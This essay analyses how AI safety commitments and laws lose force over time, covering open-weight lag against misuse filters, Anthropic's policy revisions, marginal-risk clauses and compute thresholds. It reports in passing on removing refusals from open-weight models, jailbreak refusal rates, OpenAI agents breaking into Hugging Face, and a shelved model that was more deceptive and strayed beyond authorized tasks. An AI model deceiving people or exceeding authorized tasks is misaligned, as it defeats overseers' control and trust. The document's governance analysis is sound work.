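A misuse filter can only prevent harm that its own model would have helped cause. If a hacker whom Claude refuses can get equally good help from an open-weight model, the refusal mostly just changes which model the hacker uses. The filter may still block 99 percent of dangerous requests while its effect on the number of attacks approaches zero.

How soon that happens depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose weights nobody outside the company can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. Barry, writing for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison of hacking ability alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*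 (2026) compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Fit across several models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

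These figures depend on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows until the next strong open-weight release, then drops. Barry's estimate for hacking was made before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published, so that gap may have narrowed since.

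A lag like this limits what a filter can achieve. Suppose a filter stops a fraction *S* of the harm from some new ability, and an unprotected model with the same ability appears after *L* months. From then on, a share *q* of dangerous users switch to it. Over a period of *D* months, if the danger is spread evenly, the filter stops on average

*S* × [*L* + (1 − *q*)(*D* − *L*)] / *D*

Suppose a filter initially stops 90 percent of the harm. If everyone switches (*q* = 1), the filter stops an average of 11 percent over two years when the lag is three months, and 24 percent when it is six and a half months. If only 80 percent switch, the averages are 27 percent and about 38 percent. Some people will not switch, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and removing their trained-in refusals takes some skill. The value of *q* is unknown, though, and determined attackers are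 presumably the most willing to switch.

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one of them should match it in March or early April 2027. An index combines many skills, so a model could match Astra's overall score and still fail on a network like Zero Energy, or succeed there before it matches the score.

Organizations can still use those months to fix the weaknesses that a new model could find, which would prevent much of the harm even after an unprotected model arrives. The delay also starts again with each more capable closed model, so good filters can keep the newest abilities away from most attackers, though not any one ability for long. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that let defenders use such a model before its release would give them more time than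 the public lag.

The lag may also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, the gap would close in about 11 months. Raschka's longer record gives less reason to expect this, because the lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Distillation from closed models could shorten the lag.

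Moonshot is a partial exception to the assumption that the rival model has no safeguard. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. This kind of safeguard suits open weights better than refusals do, because getting a model to stop refusing doesn't restore a missing skill.

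But the previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could also train some of the missing skill back in. And everyone else's filters stop mattering once any developer near the frontier publishes an equally capable model with nothing removed, because attackers can use that one.

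### A fixed floor or an outcome

One table in Anthropic's policy states a safeguard duty in two ways, both for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its own plan, the company commits to a fixed minimum, promising filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic instead describes an outcome, saying a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model.

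Anthropic firmly commits only to the floor. It expects to meet the outcome as well, but says it can't make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers." This is candid, since no company controls what attackers will invent, but it means the firm commitment is the one more exposed to drift.

The requirement that new filters be "as robust" as Anthropic's first ones can be read in two ways, and how vulnerable it is to policy drift depends on the reading. If new filters must stop the attacks known when Anthropic introduced the first ones, the standard stays the same while attackers improve. If they must stop the same share of today's attacks, the standard rises with the attackers' skill.

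A floor set at an older model's robustness can fall far behind what a newer model achieves. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had promised only to stay as robust as the older model, it could have let through 41 percent of these requests instead of 8.5 percent, nearly five times as many. OpenAI's account monitoring may catch some of the requests that its models don't refuse. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is how one would check a floor. It also runs new attacks on each model with its latest automated attackers, which a model could fail even if it passed all the old tests.

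Anthropic has moved toward requiring outcomes since October 2024, when it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. It now considers specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Its own history supports this view, since a list of controls in its first policy in 2023 could not have included Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in 2025.

An outcome duty has a different weakness: it can require less once a substitute is available. Whether a model makes users "more likely" to cause harm depends on the comparison. A model that gives expert help with weapons clearly makes harm more likely than it would be without such AI, but it may add little risk if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help. A company could then use marginal-risk reasoning to argue that it meets the duty with weaker filters or none. A fixed floor would require it to keep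 the filters. That may inconvenience legitimate biologists for little benefit, but it also protects against dangerous users who wouldn't have switched to the substitute, and against the mistake of believing the substitute is just as good.

A breach of the floor should be easier to prove because the floor is worded precisely, but outsiders would need Anthropic to keep the original filters and let outsiders run the same attacks against the old and new versions. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company has argued well enough that it meets the outcome.

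A drafter could keep the required performance the same but update the test, for instance by requiring filters to stop 95 percent of the attacks that a skilled outside team can devise each year. This would address much of the drift caused by better attackers, but not substitution, in which attackers switch to a rival model that the company doesn't control.

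## Does a theory about legislatures fit AI companies?

Political scientists developed the idea of drift from cases like the minimum wage and labor law, where an update has to get past many veto points. A company's safety framework faces nothing comparable, which suggests an objection to applying the theory to companies at all:

- Drift happens to rules that are hard to change.
- A company's leaders and board can rewrite its framework whenever they like.
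- They will therefore replace or reinterpret a framework that no longer suits them, and drift will occur mainly in law.

Drift is more likely when rules are hard to change, but it can happen even when they aren't. Galvin and Hacker note that policymakers may put off updating rules because they have other priorities, and company managers can do the same. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to extend more of its safeguards to models in the laboratory, but it hadn't done so when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

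Still, a company that can revise a rule easily may revise it often, and Anthropic does.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and the ninth version on 8 July 2026. The first revision came after almost 13 months, but the latest four came within 134 days, or about one every five weeks. Congress, by comparison, last revised the main law on unions in 1959.

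Anthropic's changelog records changes that loosened its rules and changes that tightened them. In October 2024 the company extended the time that improvements to a model could accumulate before a full assessment from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The trust helps choose the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In July the company promised to disclose when it redacts a report, but it also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff, though at least 200 employees must still receive them.

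This record supports the objection. Anthropic changed the text openly, which is displacement, and a rule has little time to become outdated if the company rewrites it every five weeks. But a company can revise a document often and still leave some clauses unchanged. The July 2026 version still uses Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, as the minimum standard for its filters.

### The insider footnote

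One of the smallest edits took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists "internal employees" among the attackers to stop, but a footnote to those words excludes the most dangerous employees.

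The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. Anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated and is out of scope. The exclusion grows whenever the company lets more people request access. To use invented numbers, if 50 employees could request access in 2025 and 400 could two years later, the standard would exclude eight times as many potential thieves with no change to its text. Adding the footnote was displacement, but the footnote could drift after Anthropic added it.

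Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote that people were confused about what the security standard required. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without its main new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its network.

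So the footnote settled a real ambiguity in favor of the easier reading, just before the standard came into use. Anthropic's reasons may still be sound. It argued, for example, that the danger from AI able to do entry-level research was mainly sabotage by the AI, which better protection against theft wouldn't prevent. In the footnote, Anthropic also promised stronger protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Nine months later, it turned the next of those levels into a recommendation for the whole industry.

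### The commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of its policy covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The company could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps only rarely.

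Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

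On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause, giving three main reasons. First, its tests often left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Second, politics in Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, for instance, says that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

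Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't build stronger ones in time. It replaced that promise with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on but isn't bound to meet.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought the company could achieve only by pausing for years or accepting a similar slowdown. He thought that declaring a threshold crossed would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable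 calls, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

If Karnofsky is right, a stricter safeguard can make a rule weaker, because people become less likely to admit the safeguard is needed. Suppose coverage and enforcement are perfect. A strict safeguard that stops 95 percent of the harm, but that the company triggers in only 40 percent of the cases where it should, has a protective force of 38 percent. A milder one that stops 60 percent of the harm and is triggered in 80 percent of those cases has a protective force of 48 percent. But if the company resisted the pressure well enough to trigger the strict safeguard in 70 percent of those cases, its protective force would be about 67 percent. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how much the pressure distorts decisions, which nobody has measured.

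He also argues that such policies work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company wouldn't have made them as robust without the policy. The policy had no such effect on preparation for the next level, because the goals were so daunting and abstract that staff lost their earlier urgency.

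The critics' main charge is that Anthropic broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the evidence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Critics say the company used this impression to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter regulation.

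Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revisions. Hubinger says he was only describing where the lines were and wasn't promising they would never move. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn".

The critics are right that Anthropic gave a misleading impression of its commitments. Even Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new version is better, concedes that the company and its staff had presented them as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the misunderstanding. But that doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka himself called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he thought the company should answer for having made the promise.

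Williams and Freund also came to see the change more favorably. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when that was false. They prefer an open removal to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. Their main remaining worry is that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their commitments without adding transparency.

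### What makes a framework hard to change

The removal is clear displacement, as the objection predicts. But it took longer than one would expect if leaders could rewrite rules at will. Karnofsky had pushed for the removal for about a year, and Thomas recalls a discussion, widely open to staff, of a similar policy as early as January 2025.

Formally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Only the board can block it. Reputation seems to have been the larger obstacle. Karnofsky hadn't expected people to treat the policy as a set of hard commitments that would be "very difficult to iterate on", and he complains that people now presume any loosening is dishonorable.

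Employees and recruits add to this pressure. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, and more than one executive can receive the reports. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

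None of this is a veto point in the usual sense. A Senate minority can stop a bill, but angry employees can only make a decision harder on the company, and in February Anthropic accepted that. The comparison with legislatures works better if we treat the risk to a company's reputation as a deterrent to changing the rule. A strong deterrent could itself cause drift, if a company left an outdated clause in place because any edit would look like backsliding.

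A company may also leave a rule alone because an update would mostly benefit other people. In an invented example, a stricter rule would cost a company $10 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, $5 million of which the company would bear through lawsuits and lost customers. The update would spare others $95 million of expected harm but leave the company $5 million worse off. Those who gain from drift in a legislature have to stop others from updating the rule, whereas in a company they may be in charge of the rule and can simply leave it unchanged.

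We should therefore expect companies to edit or reinterpret rules that have become too strict, and to let rules drift when they have become too weak. The known cases roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic loosened its rules on insiders and pausing by changing the text, and OpenAI left too many of its safeguards tied to release. But an edit leaves a public record and a failure to tighten a rule usually doesn't, so drift is probably underrepresented among the known cases.

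California's SB 53 makes changing a framework only slightly harder. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. On a plain reading, a company could weaken its framework, release a model that the old version would have held back, and explain the change almost a month later. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter deadline, with a promise to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

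SB 53 does punish a company that breaks its framework or makes materially misleading statements about complying with it. A company that finds its rule inconvenient is legally safer rewriting the rule than ignoring it or stretching its meaning, so the law encourages displacement over conversion. The EU's code of practice is harder to escape by rewriting a framework, because companies that sign it commit to going ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They still make that determination themselves, at least at first.

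### Standards that depend on rivals

Some company rules allow protection to fall without any edit to the rules. A company using marginal-risk reasoning justifies a risk by pointing to similar risks that other developers' systems already impose. This reasoning is often correct for each company considered alone. Suppose there are five developers, and the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 percent when all their models have safeguards. The first unprotected model raises the chance to 3 percent, because attackers need only one, and each further unprotected model adds 0.1 points. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, each of the others can truthfully say that dropping its own would add only 0.1 points. If all four do so, the chance rises to 3.4 percent. Any one company that then restored its safeguards would lower it by only 0.1 points, although all five together could bring it back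 to 1 percent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause of this kind. The company may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from dropping all its safeguards at once, but still lets it weaken them gradually as a rival weakens its own. If the rival's safeguards stop 80 percent of the harm, OpenAI's could fall from 90 percent to 81. If the rival's later fall to 60 percent, OpenAI's could fall to 61.

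A decline like this would count as drift, since the rule's text and interpretation would stay the same while other companies' behavior changed. It would also be a counterexample to the idea that drift belongs mainly to law, because the company would have written the possibility of drift into its own rule. So far this is only a possibility for Anthropic, which removed its version of the clause without having used it.

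Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower because of competitors. Under its current policy, it commits to a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong case for safety, it must match their overall level of protection and delay development until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's better safeguard that it could match at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay development to do so.

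The first of these promises is fragile because it commits Anthropic to delay only if every such competitor has strong safeguards and can prove it. If there are four, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all four do is only 24 percent. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

The policy has a veto point for marginal-risk reasoning. If the company's decision to proceed depends partly on comparing its risk with other developers', both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Outsiders have had little chance to see how firmly the trust would use its veto.

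### Who gains when Congress does nothing

In government, the dispute in 2026 was largely over who may update the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Another attempt at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, stalled that December. The White House and members of Congress revived the effort in June 2026.

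The same month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed what the company calls reverse federalism. Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add yearly audits and stronger federal testing, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as protecting young people. By contrast, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees and would let federal law preempt state laws only on the specific things it covers.

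Who gains from a stalemate depends on which law is already in place. As long as Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain, so inaction favors people who want states to regulate. If Congress passed a law preempting state rules and then did nothing more, inaction would favor companies comfortable with the federal rules, because states could no longer add stricter ones. Much the same happened in American labor law, where the Wagner Act continued to block state rules long after it had stopped protecting most workers well.

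OpenAI has good reasons for wanting one national system. Frontier risks cross state lines, and only the federal government has classified intelligence and experts on nuclear and biological weapons. The company also asks for institutions that can update standards over time. But one part of its plan would let inaction weaken safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test the most capable models before release, within a deadline. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

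If the center's budget stayed the same while models grew in number and complexity, the center would miss more deadlines and more models would reach the public untested. The law would still require every model to go through the process. OpenAI calls for adequate funding, and without some deadline an understaffed agency could hold up useful models indefinitely. Still, Congress would have to keep increasing the budget to preserve the rule's original effect, and a company that wanted less testing would benefit whenever Congress didn't.

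### New groups around old rules

Galvin and Hacker argue that drift also changes who takes part in politics. The original supporters of a drifting rule have to push back, adapt or disappear, while new groups form around the problems the rule no longer handles. Because the old rule is still in place, the new groups often have to work around it in other venues, and they tend to clash with its original supporters.

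METR resembles an original supporter that has adapted. It developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023, and it now reviews the reports that Anthropic publishes under its rewritten policy. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new policy's emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

The Midas Project is closer to a new group. It can't amend OpenAI's framework, so when it thought the company had violated the framework, it turned to another venue and alleged a violation of California law. It also puts more weight than Thomas, who works at Anthropic, on holding companies to their exact words. Thomas wishes critics would spend more time on whether the new policy is good.

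This is a better fit for Galvin and Hacker's description of how such groups behave than for their explanation of why the groups form. AI became much more powerful and more widely used during the same years, which would have attracted watchdogs even if every framework had stayed fully effective. To confirm the theory, we would need evidence that people founded a group because a particular rule had stopped working.

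Monitoring groups also depend heavily on the companies they monitor. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers partly address this. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, and its revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on working with AI companies. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with a Risk Report, but not confidential information. But Anthropic can decide whether to let anyone see the private evidence, except when its policy or the trust requires a review.

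### When companies do more than their rules require

If companies let rules drift whenever an update would cost them money, we would expect them to rarely accept costs that no rule imposes. Two decisions in late 2026 seem to contradict that prediction.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

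It isn't clear that OpenAI went beyond its rules by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The previous Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for any model at that level. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable, releasing it despite its poor alignment might have broken those rules. A company also has commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision was still costly, and it is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but OpenAI had released a successor by mid-November.

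Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights first. No incident had prompted the decision, and no published commitment clearly required it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused model launches.

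Nine months after Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, it voluntarily delayed training for six weeks. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can drop the commitment and still slow down when it thinks that makes sense. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable, though Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

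The resulting delay in dangerous capabilities may be much shorter than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the wait, so the company can use the time to improve its methods. The estimate covers only lost speed, not what Anthropic might gain from better security, which was one of the main reasons for waiting.

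Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company maintains it throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress. His group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

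Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. One reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A reputation for caution could have been especially valuable then, but a new model could have been too.

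Even if both companies acted purely out of concern for safety, their decisions are weak evidence that their frameworks still work, because a rule adds no protection if the company would have waited without it. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalize its new steps over time. Until then, the company could abandon them without changing its written policy.

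## Automatic adjustment and delegated power to update

Rule-makers can try to keep a rule from losing force by arranging its updates in advance. They can index a number in the rule, tying it to a measured quantity so that it changes without a new decision, or they can delegate to an official the power to change the rule.

### Campaign limits that rise with prices

American limits on campaign contributions show how indexing works. Inflation had been eroding the $1,000 limit on gifts from an individual to a federal candidate since 1976. In 2002 Congress raised the limit to $2,000 per election and tied it to consumer prices. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has recalculated it every two years since then. Congress doesn't have to vote on these changes, so nobody can filibuster them. In January 2025 the limit rose from $3,300 to $3,500, according to *FEC Raises Individual Federal Contribution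 Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2025), a notice from the law firm Wiley.

Indexing preserves the real value a number has when indexing begins. The limit would have had to exceed $3,000 in 2002 to match the 1976 limit after inflation, so the new $2,000 limit made up only part of the loss, and indexing has left the rest in place ever since.

Indexing one figure also leaves related figures unadjusted. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* shows that a political action committee supporting several candidates can give each of them $5,000 per election, a figure Congress never indexed. That was five times what an individual could give in 1976, but it is now less than one and a half times as much.

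A price index doesn't track everything that matters about a limit, either. *Litigating Policy Drift* points out that new technology and changing voter habits also altered what $1,000 meant in a campaign. Still, almost everyone accepts the government's price index as a fair measure of inflation. AI has no equivalent measure, so a legislator who wants to index an AI threshold must first decide what to index it to.

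### What could an AI threshold follow?

One option is to tie a compute threshold to the largest training runs, so that it rises as they grow. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) puts the average growth in training compute between 2010 and 2024 at four- to fivefold a year. We can assume fourfold growth, and that the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the 2024 estimate and lower than most newer ones.

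Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the compute that some dangerous capability requires on the day the law takes effect. A year later, a developer can reach the same capability with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold is then three times too high to catch that model, and one that the index has raised to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twelve times too high. After two years, the gap is 9-fold with the fixed threshold and 144-fold with the indexed one.

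The indexed line also gives less warning. If a capability initially needs 10²⁷ FLOP, well above both lines, the compute it needs falls below the fixed line after about 2.1 years and below the indexed line after about 11 months.

Regulators might still like the rising threshold, because it keeps the number of covered companies steady. A company whose training runs grow as fast as everyone else's stays the same distance above it, and a small company far behind the frontier stays below it. But the law would require a safety framework for a model in one year and nothing for an equally dangerous model the next, just because other companies had built something bigger.

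The opposite approach is to lower the compute threshold as the compute needed for a reference capability falls. The law would then cover every model with that capability, but it would also cover more and more companies, because the threshold would fall by a factor of three each year while the largest training runs grew fourfold.

| What happens to the line each year | How fast it falls behind a fixed capability | How fast the largest runs pull ahead of it |
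|---|---|---|
| Rises fourfold | 12-fold | They don't |
| Stays the same | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| Falls threefold | It doesn't | 12-fold |

No choice of index avoids this trade-off. If the line is multiplied by *m* each year, it falls behind a fixed capability by a factor of 3*m* annually, and the largest runs pull ahead of it by a factor of 4/*m*. The product of these two factors is always 12, so reducing one increases the other.

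Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends partly on whether a capability stays equally dangerous as it ages. Hacking ability may become less dangerous, because defenders can use better models to find and fix the weaknesses an older model could exploit. Raising the threshold would then lose less protection than the arithmetic suggests. Help with a biological weapon is different, because training larger models doesn't make people immune to a new pathogen. A single index for all catastrophic risks would ignore this difference.

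Both kinds of index also depend on data that nobody has in full. If the law set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, one company could free several rivals from their duties by training an unusually large model. The compute needed to reach a reference capability is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of somewhere between 2 and 50 each year. After three years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ could be anywhere from about 10²⁵ to less than 10²¹, so whoever made the official estimate would in effect decide which models the law covered.

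The remaining option is to drop compute and measure capability directly. A law could cover every model that scores above a fixed level on certain tests. That would include small models trained on a larger model's answers and models made more capable by better training methods, and nobody would need to estimate how fast algorithms improve. But a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until after training, and would have a reason to keep its model's scores low. The tests would also become worse at distinguishing between models as scores approached perfect. An agency could replace old tests, much as statisticians replace goods in the basket for a price index, but it would have to show that the new tests measured the same danger.

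Capability is the best of the three in principle, because it is closest to what the law is meant to control. In practice, a law could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else they must do. A dangerous model would then be missed only if it had both a low compute count and a misleading test, or if its developer was small enough to escape notice.

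### Who may move the line in Europe

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the compute threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can each block it, normally within three months. This process is far quicker than passing a new law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as imposing a statutory duty, though the words "when necessary" let the Commission judge when the duty applies.

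The threshold in the text was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of 27 July 2026, two years after the Act's publication. The EU's legislators also left the figure unchanged when they adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, in May 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would have fallen ninefold over those two years.

There are defensible reasons for waiting to change the threshold. The Commission can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below it, and it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Changing the threshold before anyone had enforced it might have seemed premature.

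The article also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions "algorithmic improvements", which let developers reach a given capability with less compute and so support a lower threshold. It also mentions better hardware efficiency, which lets more developers train with 10²⁵ FLOP and could support a higher threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second reading better, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model can leave the category because better models appear, even if it is no less dangerous than before. But AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, and a threshold that rose with the frontier would predict them less and less well.

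Kolt and colleagues found the same openness in other AI rules. All four prominent frameworks they compared included some way to adapt, but none specified what information should prompt a change. They don't consider this a defect in itself, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail in complex systems. But it makes inaction hard to challenge. If the Act had required a review of the threshold whenever ten models below it matched the best model of 2024, anyone could count the models and ask why the Commission hadn't acted.

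Delegation can also delay protection. To save time, legislators left the technical details of the rules for high-risk AI systems to others, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, with the rest still in development.

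### Who may move it in California

California's legislature kept the power to update the definitions in SB 53. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers still fit the technology, and to make recommendations. If the department concludes that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high, that threshold stays in force until legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it.

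This gives elected officials regular evidence but removes none of the veto points. If a bill had a one-in-three chance of passing each year and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 70 percent chance of passing within three years. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because mostly the same people could block the bill again. By the third year, a fixed line would also be 27 times too high on the assumptions above.

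The veto points also protect the rule from being weakened. If the Commission alone can lower a threshold, it can also raise one, and companies that would struggle to persuade a whole parliament may only need to persuade a few officials. President Biden's 2023 executive order was even easier to change than a delegated act. It required the Commerce Secretary to update its reporting conditions regularly, which should have guarded against drift, but President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

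A legislature could make the power one-sided, letting an agency tighten a threshold on its own but requiring a vote to loosen it. This would help guard against missing a dangerous model, and an agency under companies' influence could fail to tighten the threshold but could not loosen it. It would work badly for a rule that grows too strict as technology spreads, because the legislature would have to approve every relaxation, a problem the United States had with computers.

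### Ten years of raising the limit on computers

In the 1990s the US government required a license to export powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, because their militaries could use them to design weapons. The requirement applied to computers above a limit set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the president could raise that limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes to the limit in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress.

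| Date | Computers above this limit needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
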